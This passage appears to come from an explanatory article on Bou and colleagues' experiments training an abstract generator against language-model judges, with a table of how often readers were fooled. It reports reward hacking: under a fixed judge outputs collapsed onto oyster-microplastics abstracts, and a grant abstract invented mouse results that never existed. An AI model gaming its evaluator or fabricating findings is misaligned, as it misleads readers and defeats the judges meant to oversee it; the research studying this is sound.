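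Bou and colleagues found a more extreme shortcut when they trained a generator to write research abstracts. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the generator wasn't told this. With a fixed commercial language model as the judge, the reward rose steadily while the abstracts lost their variety, until 125 of 128 described Pacific oysters exposed to microplastics. This happened although the fixed judge was told that the real abstracts were biomedical. With a judge that trained alongside the generator, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and they stayed varied. The two judges also differed in other ways, including size and the kind of reward they gave, so the length experiment is better evidence for the effect of refitting itself.

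The last experiment used abstracts of US National Institutes of Health research grants. The generator had to write an abstract from only a grant's title, and the judge had 235 billion parameters. Scientists with or working towards a biomedical PhD then saw the real abstract beside a generated one and tried to pick out the generated one. If they were right 50% of the time, they did no better than chance.

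| Source of the generated abstract | Human readers fooled | Language model judges fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| The same generator before training | 44% | At most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The human result is not very decisive, because RAL's 55% has a margin of error of about nine points and the untrained generator already fooled readers 44% of the time. The increase among language model judges is much clearer, and those judges were five models not used in the training. The changes also went beyond vocabulary. Bou and colleagues report that later abstracts included hypotheses developed from preliminary findings, aims to test them, and experiments planned to rule out other explanations.

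The generator had only a title and no preliminary findings. In one abstract that fooled all five language models and most of the human readers, it reported that a new treatment had protected mice from kidney injury better than the most advanced drug in development. Real grant abstracts often report such results, so inventing one made the text more convincing. The judge had no laboratory records to check the claim against, so the contrast could not lower the reward for a plausible experiment that never took place.
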